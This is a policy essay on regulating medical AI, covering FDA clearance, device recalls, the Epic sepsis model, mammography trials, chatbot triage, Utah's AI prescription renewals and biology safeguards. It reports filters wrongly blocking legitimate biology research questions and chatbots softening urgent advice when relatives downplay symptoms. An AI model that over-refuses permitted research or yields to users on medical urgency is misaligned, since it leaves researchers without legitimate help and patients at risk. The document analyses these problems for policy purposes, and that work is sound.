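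Change plans are a good model for other AI regulators because they settle in advance which changes are acceptable. Boeing, by contrast, strengthened the 737 MAX's flight software after describing a weaker version to the aviation regulator. But companies with change plans run the tests themselves, so the FDA still needs to inspect their records. It is also hard to tell how many companies use these plans. Alshahrani found only two entries on the FDA's list whose names mentioned one, but names are an unreliable way to count them.

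### What companies test before clearance

Few AI devices go through the kind of trial that a new drug needs. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* examined the public documents for 717 radiology devices. Companies had tested 5% of them prospectively, meaning on new patients as they arrived instead of on old records. They had tested 8% with a person using the device.

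In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026), a search of trial registers and published research found registered prospective trials for just 34 devices. Three had been tested for their effect on outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions.

These figures probably make the FDA's review look weaker than it is, because companies give the agency more information than it publishes. In April 2026 the FDA described several years of applications that it had eventually cleared for one type of scan-reading software. It had first put every one on hold, partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results, Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. Many of the companies had already won clearance for similar products. This is strong evidence that review before sale catches real problems, although it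 covers only one type of device.

Even a well-tested program can fail to help. In 1998 the FDA gave full approval to software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms, and many American clinics adopted such software. A 2015 study led by the radiologist Constance Lehman compared more than 600,000 mammograms read with and without it and found no improvement in accuracy. The National Center for Health Research's *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026) notes that a 2007 study had already found more false alarms with the software. The software could find cancers but did not help radiologists read mammograms more accurately, so a regulator should test such software together with its users.

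### Recalls of AI devices

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, looked for recalls of 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised. They found 182 recalls, affecting 60 of the devices (6.3%). The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement.

Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation, meaning a test on patients or their past records. This estimate adjusts for the company's type, the device's age and its medical field. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch products too early.

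The risk of a recall seems to be highest soon after clearance. After allowing for the devices' different ages, the researchers estimated that about 3.4% had a first recall within one year, another 3.1% in the next two years, and 1.7% in the two years after that. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, but that share could overstate the early risk because many of the devices were too new to have had a late recall.

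The study is weaker evidence about harm to patients. A recall may mean a company sent out a software fix before anyone was hurt, and a company that monitors its products well may issue more recalls than a careless one. The researchers also counted a recall once for each device it covered, so a single fault could appear several times. They relied on public summaries, which may leave out validation that took place. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm the figures.

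Lee and colleagues propose either requiring prospective tests or giving devices temporary clearances that lapse unless the company supplies confirming data. Temporary clearance is more attractive for moderate-risk software because patients would get useful products quickly and the company would have a strong reason to finish its research.

### The sepsis alarm

The FDA has never reviewed some of the software that affects patients most. Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic patient records, gave hospitals a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it, although there was little independent research on its accuracy.

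In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays. At the alarm level they examined, the results for every 1,000 stays were roughly as follows:

| Result | Stays per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Patient developed sepsis | 66 |
| Model raised an alarm | 181 |
| Alarm was correct | 22 |
| Alarm was false | 159 |
| Model missed the sepsis | 44 |

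The model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Many of its correct alarms were of little use because doctors were already treating the patient. In only about five of every 1,000 stays, it identified a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. Staff who answer 181 alarms to find five such patients may start to ignore the alarms.

Epic objected that hospitals were supposed to adjust its sepsis model before using it. In 2022 it changed the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data first. That advice confirms that a hospital could not safely rely on accuracy figures from elsewhere. The FDA showed that it could review such products in 2024, when it authorised another company's sepsis software through the De Novo route.

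### The looser rules of January 2026

On 6 January 2026 the FDA reduced its oversight of decision-support and wellness software. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The agency did not ask for public comment first, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) describes as unusual for changes of this size.

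Under the 2022 guidance, software that gave a doctor a single recommendation, or a risk score for a particular disease, counted as a device. The FDA now says it will generally not enforce the rules against software that offers one recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. It will also not enforce them against some software that produces risk scores, such as a program that predicts future heart problems from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test.

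The same program would need review if it predicted a heart problem within the next 24 hours. A doctor has little time to question an urgent warning, and the FDA still treats software for urgent decisions as a device. A sepsis alarm would therefore probably remain under FDA authority. But the guidance does not specify where the cutoff lies between 24 hours and several years.

The new wellness guidance lets companies sell wearables that estimate blood pressure or blood glucose without FDA review if the products are non-invasive and make no medical claims. In 2025 the FDA had warned the company WHOOP that measuring blood pressure was inherently medical. A device may now suggest seeing a doctor but may not say that the reading is abnormal. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to confuse people.

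Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. Akin Gump's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026) describes a more deregulatory approach and notes that the FDA also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. Honigman's *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* describes more flexibility in certain areas but no wholesale revision. Gonzalez and Newberger think the FDA was sometimes too cautious about low-risk software but worry about risk scores that nobody has properly validated.

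The FDA is right to spend its time on more dangerous products, but a doctor who sees a risk score cannot tell whether the program that produced it was accurate for similar patients. The agency could exempt risk-score programs from review and still require companies to publish how they tested them. That would cost much less than an application, and researchers could find bad models sooner.

### What delay would cost: the Swedish mammography trial

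The best evidence that medical AI can help patients comes from a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. Researchers randomly assigned the women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

| Measure | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
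|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the full results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The interval-cancer rates come from HealthDay (2026), and the detection rates from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, which also reports that AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%.

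Interval cancers were the trial's main measure, because a screening programme can find more cancers by detecting some that would never have caused harm. A fall in interval cancers suggests that the programme is finding dangerous cancers earlier. They were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial established that AI was not meaningfully worse on this measure, and it may well be better. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports a 16% lower rate of invasive interval cancers. The trial did not measure whether fewer women died.

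These results make it possible to estimate how many cancers screening would miss because of a delay. If a country screens a million women a year and gets the same benefit, AI would find about 1,400 more cancers a year at screening. With a delay of 134 days, the median length of a 510(k) review, screening would miss about 500 of them. The full results came almost five years after the trial began, and if the country had waited for them, screening would have missed more than 6,500.

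Not all those women would be harmed, because doctors would find many of the cancers later and still treat them successfully, and some would never have become dangerous. The difference in interval cancers, if it is real, is about 210 women a year. Even so, requiring a trial this long before any product is sold would do a lot of harm when the product works. The earlier American mammography software shows the opposite danger, because clinics used it for years without much benefit.

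No regulator had required the Swedish trial. The software was already on sale, and the researchers studied it while using it in a normal screening programme. This is a good pattern for a regulator to encourage, for example by clearing a product after a shorter test and then making wider use depend on a trial within the health service. According to ecancer, the trial's investigators think their results could justify using AI in screening, particularly where radiologists are scarce.

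But the results apply to one program in one country. The trial used version 1.7 of Transpara, and a newer version is already available. Most American clinics have only one radiologist read each mammogram, so AI would save them less work and might change accuracy by a different amount.

### What monitoring after release catches and misses

Companies must tell the FDA when they learn that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could cause one. Hospitals must also report these deaths and injuries, but individual doctors generally do not have to. This system catches obvious faults reasonably well, such as a program that crashes or attaches a result to the wrong patient.

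Incident reporting is much worse at catching wrong answers from AI than malfunctions. If software fails to mark a tumour and the radiologist also misses it, the cancer may not become apparent for a year or more, and the doctor who eventually finds it may not know that AI was involved. Alshahrani cites a study of 943 reports about AI devices, most of which described malfunctions. Many lacked the information needed to tell whether the AI had caused the problem.

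A single hospital will also struggle to notice a gradual decline in the software's accuracy. Suppose it screens 5,000 women a year, of whom 40 have cancer. If screening finds 80% of the cancers, the hospital misses 8. If a new scanner makes the software less accurate and the rate falls to 70%, it misses 12. But even without a fault, it would miss 12 or more in about 9% of years by chance. If 100 such hospitals had the same fault and shared their results, they would see the total missed rise from about 800 to 1,200, which is very unlikely to be chance.

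Medical AI that has been tested on past data may need adjusting before it is used on current patients. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers tested Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service, and it found more cancers than the first radiologist had. They then ran it on 9,266 current cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect patients' care. The new data differed enough from the old that they had to reset the score at which the software flagged a case.

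The American College of Radiology (2026), which represents more than 40,000 physicians and medical physicists, already runs a registry that compares how AI performs at different sites. The College wanted the FDA to require companies to take part if the agency stopped reviewing their products before sale. A national registry would be worth having even with that review, because tests before sale cannot show how a product will perform after a hospital's scanners or patients change. The registry would need funding, since American hospitals receive no dedicated payment for monitoring AI.

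Congress has asked the FDA to report whether it needs new powers to monitor AI devices after release. The question matters more now because the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about generative AI devices before they are sold in return for more monitoring afterward, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). That trade would be bad for patients until monitoring can reliably find the devices' wrong answers.

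### The dispute over exempting scan-reading software

In October 2025 Harrison.ai, an Australian company that makes software for reading scans, asked the FDA to exempt several types of radiology AI from 510(k) review. Under its proposal, a company that already had a clearance for this kind of software could release new products without another review, provided it monitored them after release and supplied them only to sites that trained their users. Harrison.ai called the existing rules "burdensome and ill-suited to the rapidly evolving nature of AI", according to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*.

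The company argues partly on behalf of patients, who gain nothing from a good product while it waits for clearance. A company that sells many similar programs may also have to prepare a separate application for each. Rogers's research on device rules gives the argument some support, because it found no detectable decline in safety when the FDA relaxed its rules for established types of device.

Members of the American College of Radiology feared that the change would shift the work of checking products to hospitals. A large teaching hospital might manage this, but a small practice would have to trust the manufacturer. The college did not reject exemptions outright, but besides the registry, it asked for public summaries of each product's performance and suggested that the FDA might audit a company before its first exemption. The Radiological Society of North America objected that the exemption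 would cover entirely new products as well as small changes to old ones.

The National Center for Health Research, a public health think tank that assesses medical products, argued that many patients could be harmed before routine monitoring revealed a fault. It wanted software that affects serious diagnoses to stay under review unless strong evidence showed that it helped patients. It also wanted companies to report results separately for different groups of patients, because a good average can hide poor performance for some of them. Public summaries of devices rarely let readers compare groups. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covered 691 devices, only 31 of which had summaries that described the demographics of study participants.

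The FDA refused the petition in April 2026. It said that a clearance for one product does not show that a company will develop the next one well, since software that finds a fracture needs different data and tests from software that judges whether a lump is cancerous. The agency also rejected the claim that radiologists would easily notice errors. When the software marks a suspicious area on a mammogram, often only a biopsy can show whether it was right. Carey reports more than 45 public comments, most of which opposed the exemption.

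The refusal was right on the evidence available. If the FDA found problems in every application for one type of software, including those from experienced companies, it could not safely assume that experience was enough. The agency suggested change plans instead, which would save companies some applications without letting them release new products unchecked. If a registry later showed that a type of software performed consistently well across many hospitals, the case for an exemption would be much stronger.

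### Europe's two laws and Britain's commission

In the European Union, private organisations called notified bodies check most medical software before it can be sold. National governments appoint and supervise them. Software that helps doctors diagnose or treat patients usually needs this check under the EU's medical device law, and AI software that needs it also counts as high-risk under the AI Act. A company selling AI software that reads chest X-rays would therefore have to comply with both laws.

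The two laws overlap in much of their content. Both require companies to manage risks, keep technical documents and monitor products after sale. The AI Act adds more specific rules on training data and on automatically recording what the software does. It also requires hospitals to have trained people oversee the software and to monitor how it works. American radiologists have asked for something similar, along with the money to do it.

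The 2026 changes to the AI Act postponed its high-risk rules for products such as medical devices by a year, to August 2028. A separate European Commission proposal from December 2025 would stop those rules from applying directly to medical devices and rely mainly on device law, to which the Commission could add AI requirements later. Device makers have long complained about doing the same paperwork twice, and a single check makes sense. But the EU should write the duties on data and hospital monitoring into device law before it removes them from the AI Act. Otherwise, patients will lose those protections before they take effect.

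Britain still uses device rules based on older European law. These let the makers of some medical software certify it themselves, although a similar product would need an outside check in the EU. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has said it wants to move more software into stricter classes. Since June 2025, companies have had stronger duties to monitor devices in use in Great Britain.

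In September 2025 the MHRA set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise it on new rules. The chair is Alastair Denniston, a doctor and professor who studies medical AI, and the deputy chair is Henrietta Hughes, the patient safety commissioner for England. The commission's members include clinicians, patient advocates and people from technology companies such as Google and Microsoft. Officials need to learn what companies know about their products, but companies also have an interest in lighter rules, so it helps that the deputy chair is someone whose job is to speak for patients.

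The commission can only advise, and the MHRA and the government will decide what to adopt. Britain has an important advantage over the United States because most British hospitals belong to a single public health service. Britain could require them to report AI performance in a common format and compare the results nationally, which would reveal gradual failures that a single hospital cannot detect.

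## Medical uses of general AI models: who should decide, and how strictly

Millions of people ask general chatbots about their symptoms, although no medical regulator has checked the answers. Agencies like the FDA and the MHRA review products that companies sell for medical purposes. A general AI model can do medical work even if no one sells it for that purpose. The same model may also help people design a drug or a virus. It is often unclear which regulator should be responsible, or whether any of them is.

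### Health advice from general chatbots

American law defines a medical device by what its maker intends it for. A company that advertises a chatbot for diagnosing chest pain therefore needs FDA authorisation, but one that sells the same model as a general assistant normally does not, even if thousands of users ask it about their chest pain.

ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched on 7 January 2026, is close to the line between a general product and a medical one. OpenAI says it is not for diagnosis or treatment, but one of its purposes is to advise people how urgently to see a clinician, according to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. The researchers gave it 60 cases written by doctors, each in 16 versions. It recognised classic emergencies such as strokes, but in 52% of emergency cases its advice was not urgent enough. For example, it advised seeing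 a doctor within a day or two for a dangerous complication of diabetes. In borderline cases, it often became less cautious if a friend or relative had played down the symptoms.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* examined 150 answers from each of three models to questions about breathing problems. Fifty of each model's answers concerned high-risk cases.

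| Model | Not urgent enough, all answers | Not urgent enough, high-risk cases | Too urgent, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 4.7% | 8% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.3% | 16% | 6.7% |
| Grok 4.1 | 13.3% | 22% | 7.3% |

These error rates are far below the 52% in the ChatGPT Health test, probably in part because that test included many deliberately difficult cases. Regulators therefore need a common set of cases to compare chatbots fairly.

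They should also test chatbots with ordinary people. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people medical scenarios and let some of them consult a chatbot. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people without a chatbot. Chatbot users often left out important details or overlooked the right answer. The models tested are now old, but newer ones still depend on what users tell them.

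There is little evidence about how many people chatbots have harmed. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review of earlier tools, found advice that was not urgent enough in 2% to 17.2% of cases, but no study reported a serious injury caused by the AI. Studies can easily miss such injuries, because someone who stays at home on bad advice may never tell a researcher. Banning chatbots from answering health questions would also hurt people who cannot reach a doctor at night and have no other source of advice.

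In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. According to Mondaq, the agency asks whether telling patients to "talk to your doctor" makes a chatbot's advice any less directive. Regulators should give a disclaimer little weight if most users ignore it. But Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the paper does not settle which chatbots are devices, and that formal policy may be months or years away.

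### Mental-health chatbots since November 2025

The FDA's advisers on digital health met on 6 November 2025 to discuss generative AI for mental health. When staff asked them to consider a chatbot that doctors could prescribe to depressed children, the panel fell silent. "Our committee is so concerned that we don't know what to say," said its chair, the cardiologist Ami Bhatt, according to Law360. National Law Review's *Today's Goldilocks Problem* (2026) lists dangers the FDA raised at the meeting, including chatbots missing suicidal thoughts and patients forming unhealthy attachments to chatbots.

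Moen's *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (2026) found from the FDA's device list that the agency had not authorised any generative AI product for a mental-health condition by 29 September 2026. The FDA has been more willing to clear a language model for a narrow task. In UpDoc's diabetes app, the model talks to patients, but a fixed algorithm calculates their insulin doses under a plan set by their doctor, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*.

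The FDA also lets some patients use AI therapy before it is authorised. Its TEMPO pilot covers devices for several chronic conditions, including depression and anxiety. Companies may supply these devices through a new Medicare programme if clinicians supervise the treatment and the companies collect data to apply for authorisation later. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* reports that in August 2026 the agency admitted Limbic to the pilot. Limbic's AI agent holds 20-minute therapy sessions by phone.

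*Early Lessons on What It Takes* (Giese, 2026) describes Limbic's main study, in which 227 volunteers each had one session with a human therapist, an ordinary language model, or the same kind of model with Limbic's software around it. Clinicians rated the transcripts without knowing which was which. Limbic's version scored 4.5 on average, compared with 3.2 for the ordinary models, and it also scored higher than the human therapists. But the ratings measured technique in a single session, not whether anyone recovered, and the volunteers had reported no risk of self-harm.

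Limbic excludes suicidal patients from its phone service, and clinicians receive safety alerts. These precautions matter because its detector for suicidal thoughts and danger to others had an F1 score of only 0.69 out of 1 in tests. The F1 score combines the share of dangerous messages a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. If the two shares were equal, the detector missed about 31% of the dangerous messages.

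A small, supervised trial like this is a reasonable way to learn about a promising treatment. However, FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* allows companies to ask for relief from the rules on informed consent and ethics review. The agency should refuse such requests when the patients are depressed. FDA Law Blog's *You Better Move Fast* (2025) also questions whether the FDA has clear legal authority to let some devices skip authorisation while similar ones must wait. Limbic's service may also be illegal in Illinois, which has banned AI from conducting therapy since August 2025.

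OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 that more than a million people a week showed signs of suicidal planning or intent in conversations with ChatGPT. A company must satisfy the FDA if it says its chatbot treats depression, but it needs no medical review if it makes no such claim, even if its chatbot reaches far more depressed people. The law therefore discourages companies from running the trials that would justify a medical claim.

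### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has a contract with the company Doctronic under which an AI system does part of a doctor's job by renewing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The state agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to the contract, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

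A patient proves who they are and that they are in Utah, then answers questions about their health. The AI either recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a doctor. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment, or renew injections or controlled drugs. Doctronic charges $4 and carries malpractice insurance that holds the AI to a doctor's standard, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

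In the pilot's first phase, doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the patient gets the drug. They would then check 10% of cases, and later a random sample. Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, so the AI had not yet renewed prescriptions on its own.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the results of the first five months as percentages. For every 1,000 requests, they work out roughly as follows:

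| AI's decision | Doctors' view | Requests per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First doctor wanted more information, second agreed with the AI | 43 |
| Renew | Neither doctor agreed | 22 |
| Refer to a doctor | Doctor agreed | 193 |
| Refer to a doctor | Doctor thought the AI too cautious | 87 |

The results are encouraging, but the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. A second doctor looked only at cases where the first had disagreed with the AI, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. The state has begun an independent review. Doctronic says it can adjust the system to approve more requests, which would help some of the 87 patients but might also add to the 22.

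The second phase could easily miss rare mistakes. If one renewal in 1,000 is seriously wrong, 10,000 renewals will include ten serious errors. Doctors who check a random 10% of cases have about a 35% chance of missing all ten. They should check a larger share of cases where the patient takes several drugs or has abnormal test results, and pharmacists should report problems directly to the state.

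After about three months, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a determined user might exploit, but the state thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary patients unlikely. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle says that not taking medicines as prescribed causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that difficulty getting prescriptions causes about 30% of the problem. If he is even roughly right, needless delay could also cause deaths, so the state should measure whether patients in the pilot miss fewer doses.

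In April, Utah's medical licensing board, which had learned of the pilot only after its launch, demanded that the state suspend it. The board and the state's AI office have since set up a joint working group. By October, three more companies had joined the experiment, along with Intermountain and University of Utah Health (Bruce 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

In January the FDA told Politico that the Utah pilot was outside its purview. Yet the agency's August discussion paper gives prescribing as an example of what a fully autonomous medical device might do. American states license doctors and the FDA regulates devices, so software that prescribes could fall under both systems or neither. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* explains that state laws generally assume a medical licence holder is human.

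In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) says the FDA paper suggests testing generative AI somewhat like medical trainees, with examinations, supervised practice and periodic reassessment. The idea is sensible, but a software update can change an AI clinician overnight, so any permission should apply only to the version tested.

### Biology safeguards and access for researchers

Information about how a virus spreads can help someone make a vaccine or a weapon. Developers therefore block some biology questions, inevitably including some from legitimate researchers.

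Anthropic and OpenAI try to reduce the harm their safeguards do to research by giving vetted scientists wider access. In November 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while biomedical research organisations can apply to use Claude Mythos 5.2, as the company explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI announced a special access programme for life scientists in 2025.

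An average refusal rate can obscure how often filters block biologists' legitimate questions. In a January 2025 paper, Anthropic's researchers reported that a set of filters reduced successful jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in tests, while refusals of ordinary traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points. At that rate, the filters would wrongly block 3,800 of a million harmless requests. If 20,000 of the million were about biology and all the blocked requests were among them, the filters would block 19% of the biology requests and none of the others. Anthropic later said it had greatly reduced its filters' false alarms.

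Evidence of how much refusals hinder research is mostly anecdotal, because AI companies hold the records of how often their models refuse. An AI regulator could require them to publish refusal rates for a standard set of legitimate biology questions. China has a comparable rule, which limits how many acceptable questions a chatbot may refuse.

Vetting also has drawbacks. A large university can easily prove that it does genuine research, but a start-up or a laboratory in a poor country may find this harder, and a rejected scientist has no independent body to appeal to. Each developer also runs its own checks, so a scientist may need several approvals. The US government already vets people who work with the most dangerous pathogens, and an AI regulator could build on that system so that every developer accepted the same approval. The FDA is less suited to this job because it mainly reviews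 products, and much early research never leads to one.

### Faster approval for drugs designed with AI

Amodei argues for approving AI-designed medicines faster while controlling frontier models strictly. A new drug typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory process, partly because regulators assume that most candidates will fail or prove unsafe. Amodei expects AI to produce many more candidates, with larger benefits and fewer side effects. If he is right, the present system would keep good drugs from patients for years.

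He suggests that regulators decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept three kinds of shortcut. Computer simulation could replace some animal tests and help researchers choose doses. Surrogate measures, such as the amount of a harmful protein in the brain, could show an effect before researchers can tell whether patients stay well. Trials could recruit fewer people, partly by comparing treated patients with a synthetic control arm built from earlier patients' records instead of with volunteers who receive a placebo.

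A powerful drug does need a smaller trial. A common rule of thumb for the number of patients in each group is:

n ≈ 16 / d²

Here d is the average benefit divided by the normal variation between patients (the standard deviation). A trial of a drug with a d of 0.2 needs about 400 patients in each group, while a d of 0.8 requires only 25. But a trial that treats 400 people has about a 33% chance of revealing a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000, and a trial that treats 25 has only a 2.5% chance. A small trial can prove that a drug works but reveal very little about its safety, so patients would depend more on monitoring after approval.

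Surrogate measures can be badly misleading. In the 1980s doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting them to prevent deaths. In a later, large trial, 63 of 755 patients taking either of two of these drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo. In 2021 the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it removed a protein called amyloid from the brain, although its trials gave conflicting evidence about its effect on patients' memory. Its maker abandoned it in 2024. Another drug that removes amyloid did slow the disease modestly, so a surrogate measure can be useful even if it isn't reliable for every drug.

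Simulations have the same problem, because researchers have to check them against real patients. This is hardest for an entirely new type of drug, which has no earlier results. Amodei accepts that the methods must work before regulators rely on them, so the dispute is mainly about how much proof is enough. Regulators could ask companies to register a simulation's predictions before each ordinary trial. After enough trials, they would know how often the simulation was wrong and could drop the tests it predicted well.

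Combining strict rules for models with looser ones for medicines also suits AI companies. Anthropic sells its models to drug companies, and Demis Hassabis runs Isomorphic Labs, which designs drugs with AI. Faster drug approval would make their products more valuable, and strict rules for models could keep out competitors. But there is a good reason to treat the two differently, because a model can harm anyone, whereas a drug mainly endangers patients who also stand to benefit from it. Even so, Vioxx showed how much harm a drug can do before its maker withdraws it.

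### Rentosertib

Rentosertib, a treatment for the deadly lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is one of the most advanced drugs designed with AI. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule. The company went from choosing the protein to having a candidate drug in about 18 months, and volunteers received the first doses in late 2021.

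In a 12-week trial of 71 patients in China, the 18 patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air at the end than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The result is promising, but chance could explain much of the difference in groups this small, and some patients left the trial because of liver problems.

Insilico dosed the first patient in its Phase 3 trial on 9 September 2026, according to *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*. The company calls it the first Phase 3 trial of a drug created with generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval in three to four years if all goes well. Testing in people would then have taken eight or nine years in total, so AI has shortened the design of this drug much more than its testing and approval.

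That supports Amodei's worry about delay, especially as many people with this disease die within five years of diagnosis, but it does not show that Insilico could safely skip Phase 3. Lung capacity is already an accepted surrogate measure for the disease, and the FDA relied on it to approve two other drugs in 2014. But doctors lack evidence from enough patients over a long enough time, particularly about the drug's effects on the liver. If early Phase 3 results are very good, the FDA could approve the drug provisionally while the trial continues.

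### Three ways to divide the work

Governments could give one AI regulator responsibility for every use of AI, leave medicine entirely to medical regulators, or have an AI regulator oversee models while medical regulators oversee their medical uses.

| Arrangement | Who or what it leaves unprotected | What it needlessly delays |
|---|---|---|
| One AI regulator for everything | Patients, while its staff learn medicine | Simple medical products that wait behind frontier models |
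| Medical regulators alone | The public, from biological weapons and break-ins during tests | Products built on the same model, if each maker must test the whole model again |
| An AI regulator for models, medical regulators for uses | People who get health advice from general chatbots, if each regulator leaves them to the other | Products that need both reviews, if one must finish before the other starts |

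A single AI regulator would be a poor choice for medicine. It would have to hire its own experts on drug doses and breast scans, and a hospital would have to deal with different agencies for two programs that do the same job, only because one uses AI. But medical regulators alone would handle the gravest dangers of AI worse than a single AI regulator would, since those dangers lie outside their authority.

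Sharing the work is the best of the three options, and the FDA's discussion paper already leans that way. Under its approach, the FDA would judge the finished medical device, not the general model inside it. Limbic's study suggests this can work, because the four ordinary models it tested varied in quality but performed much more alike with Limbic's software around them.

A company that builds a medical device on a general AI model cannot stop the model's developer from changing or retiring it. The FDA suggests that developers could voluntarily file information about their models, which device makers could cite in their applications. An AI regulator could make such filings compulsory for the largest developers and require them to give notice before changing a model that medical products depend on.

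Under this arrangement, the AI regulator should review a model once, not once for every product that uses it. If its review took 30 days and the FDA's took the usual 134, a company that had to finish one before starting the other would wait 164 days. It would wait only 134 if the reviews ran at the same time, or if the model had already passed the AI regulator's review. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warned the FDA that regulation that was too strict or too loose could delay patients' access. An accident under loose rules, for example, could make hospitals distrust good products too.

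The law would also have to say who is responsible for general chatbots. Medical regulators should write the tests for health advice, because they know which mistakes can kill people, and the AI regulator should run them along with its other tests before a popular model's release. Developers should publish the results, and the medical regulator should be able to order them to fix a serious fault, such as telling people with a medical emergency to go to bed. Developers should not need the medical regulator's approval for every new version, because waiting for it would leave people with older models that may give worse advice.

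If AI prescribes drugs, a medical regulator would need to judge the software, and state licensing boards would need to decide which parts of a doctor's job it may do. An AI-designed drug like rentosertib needs only the medical regulator, because the molecule affects a patient's liver in the same way whether a chemist or a computer designed it.
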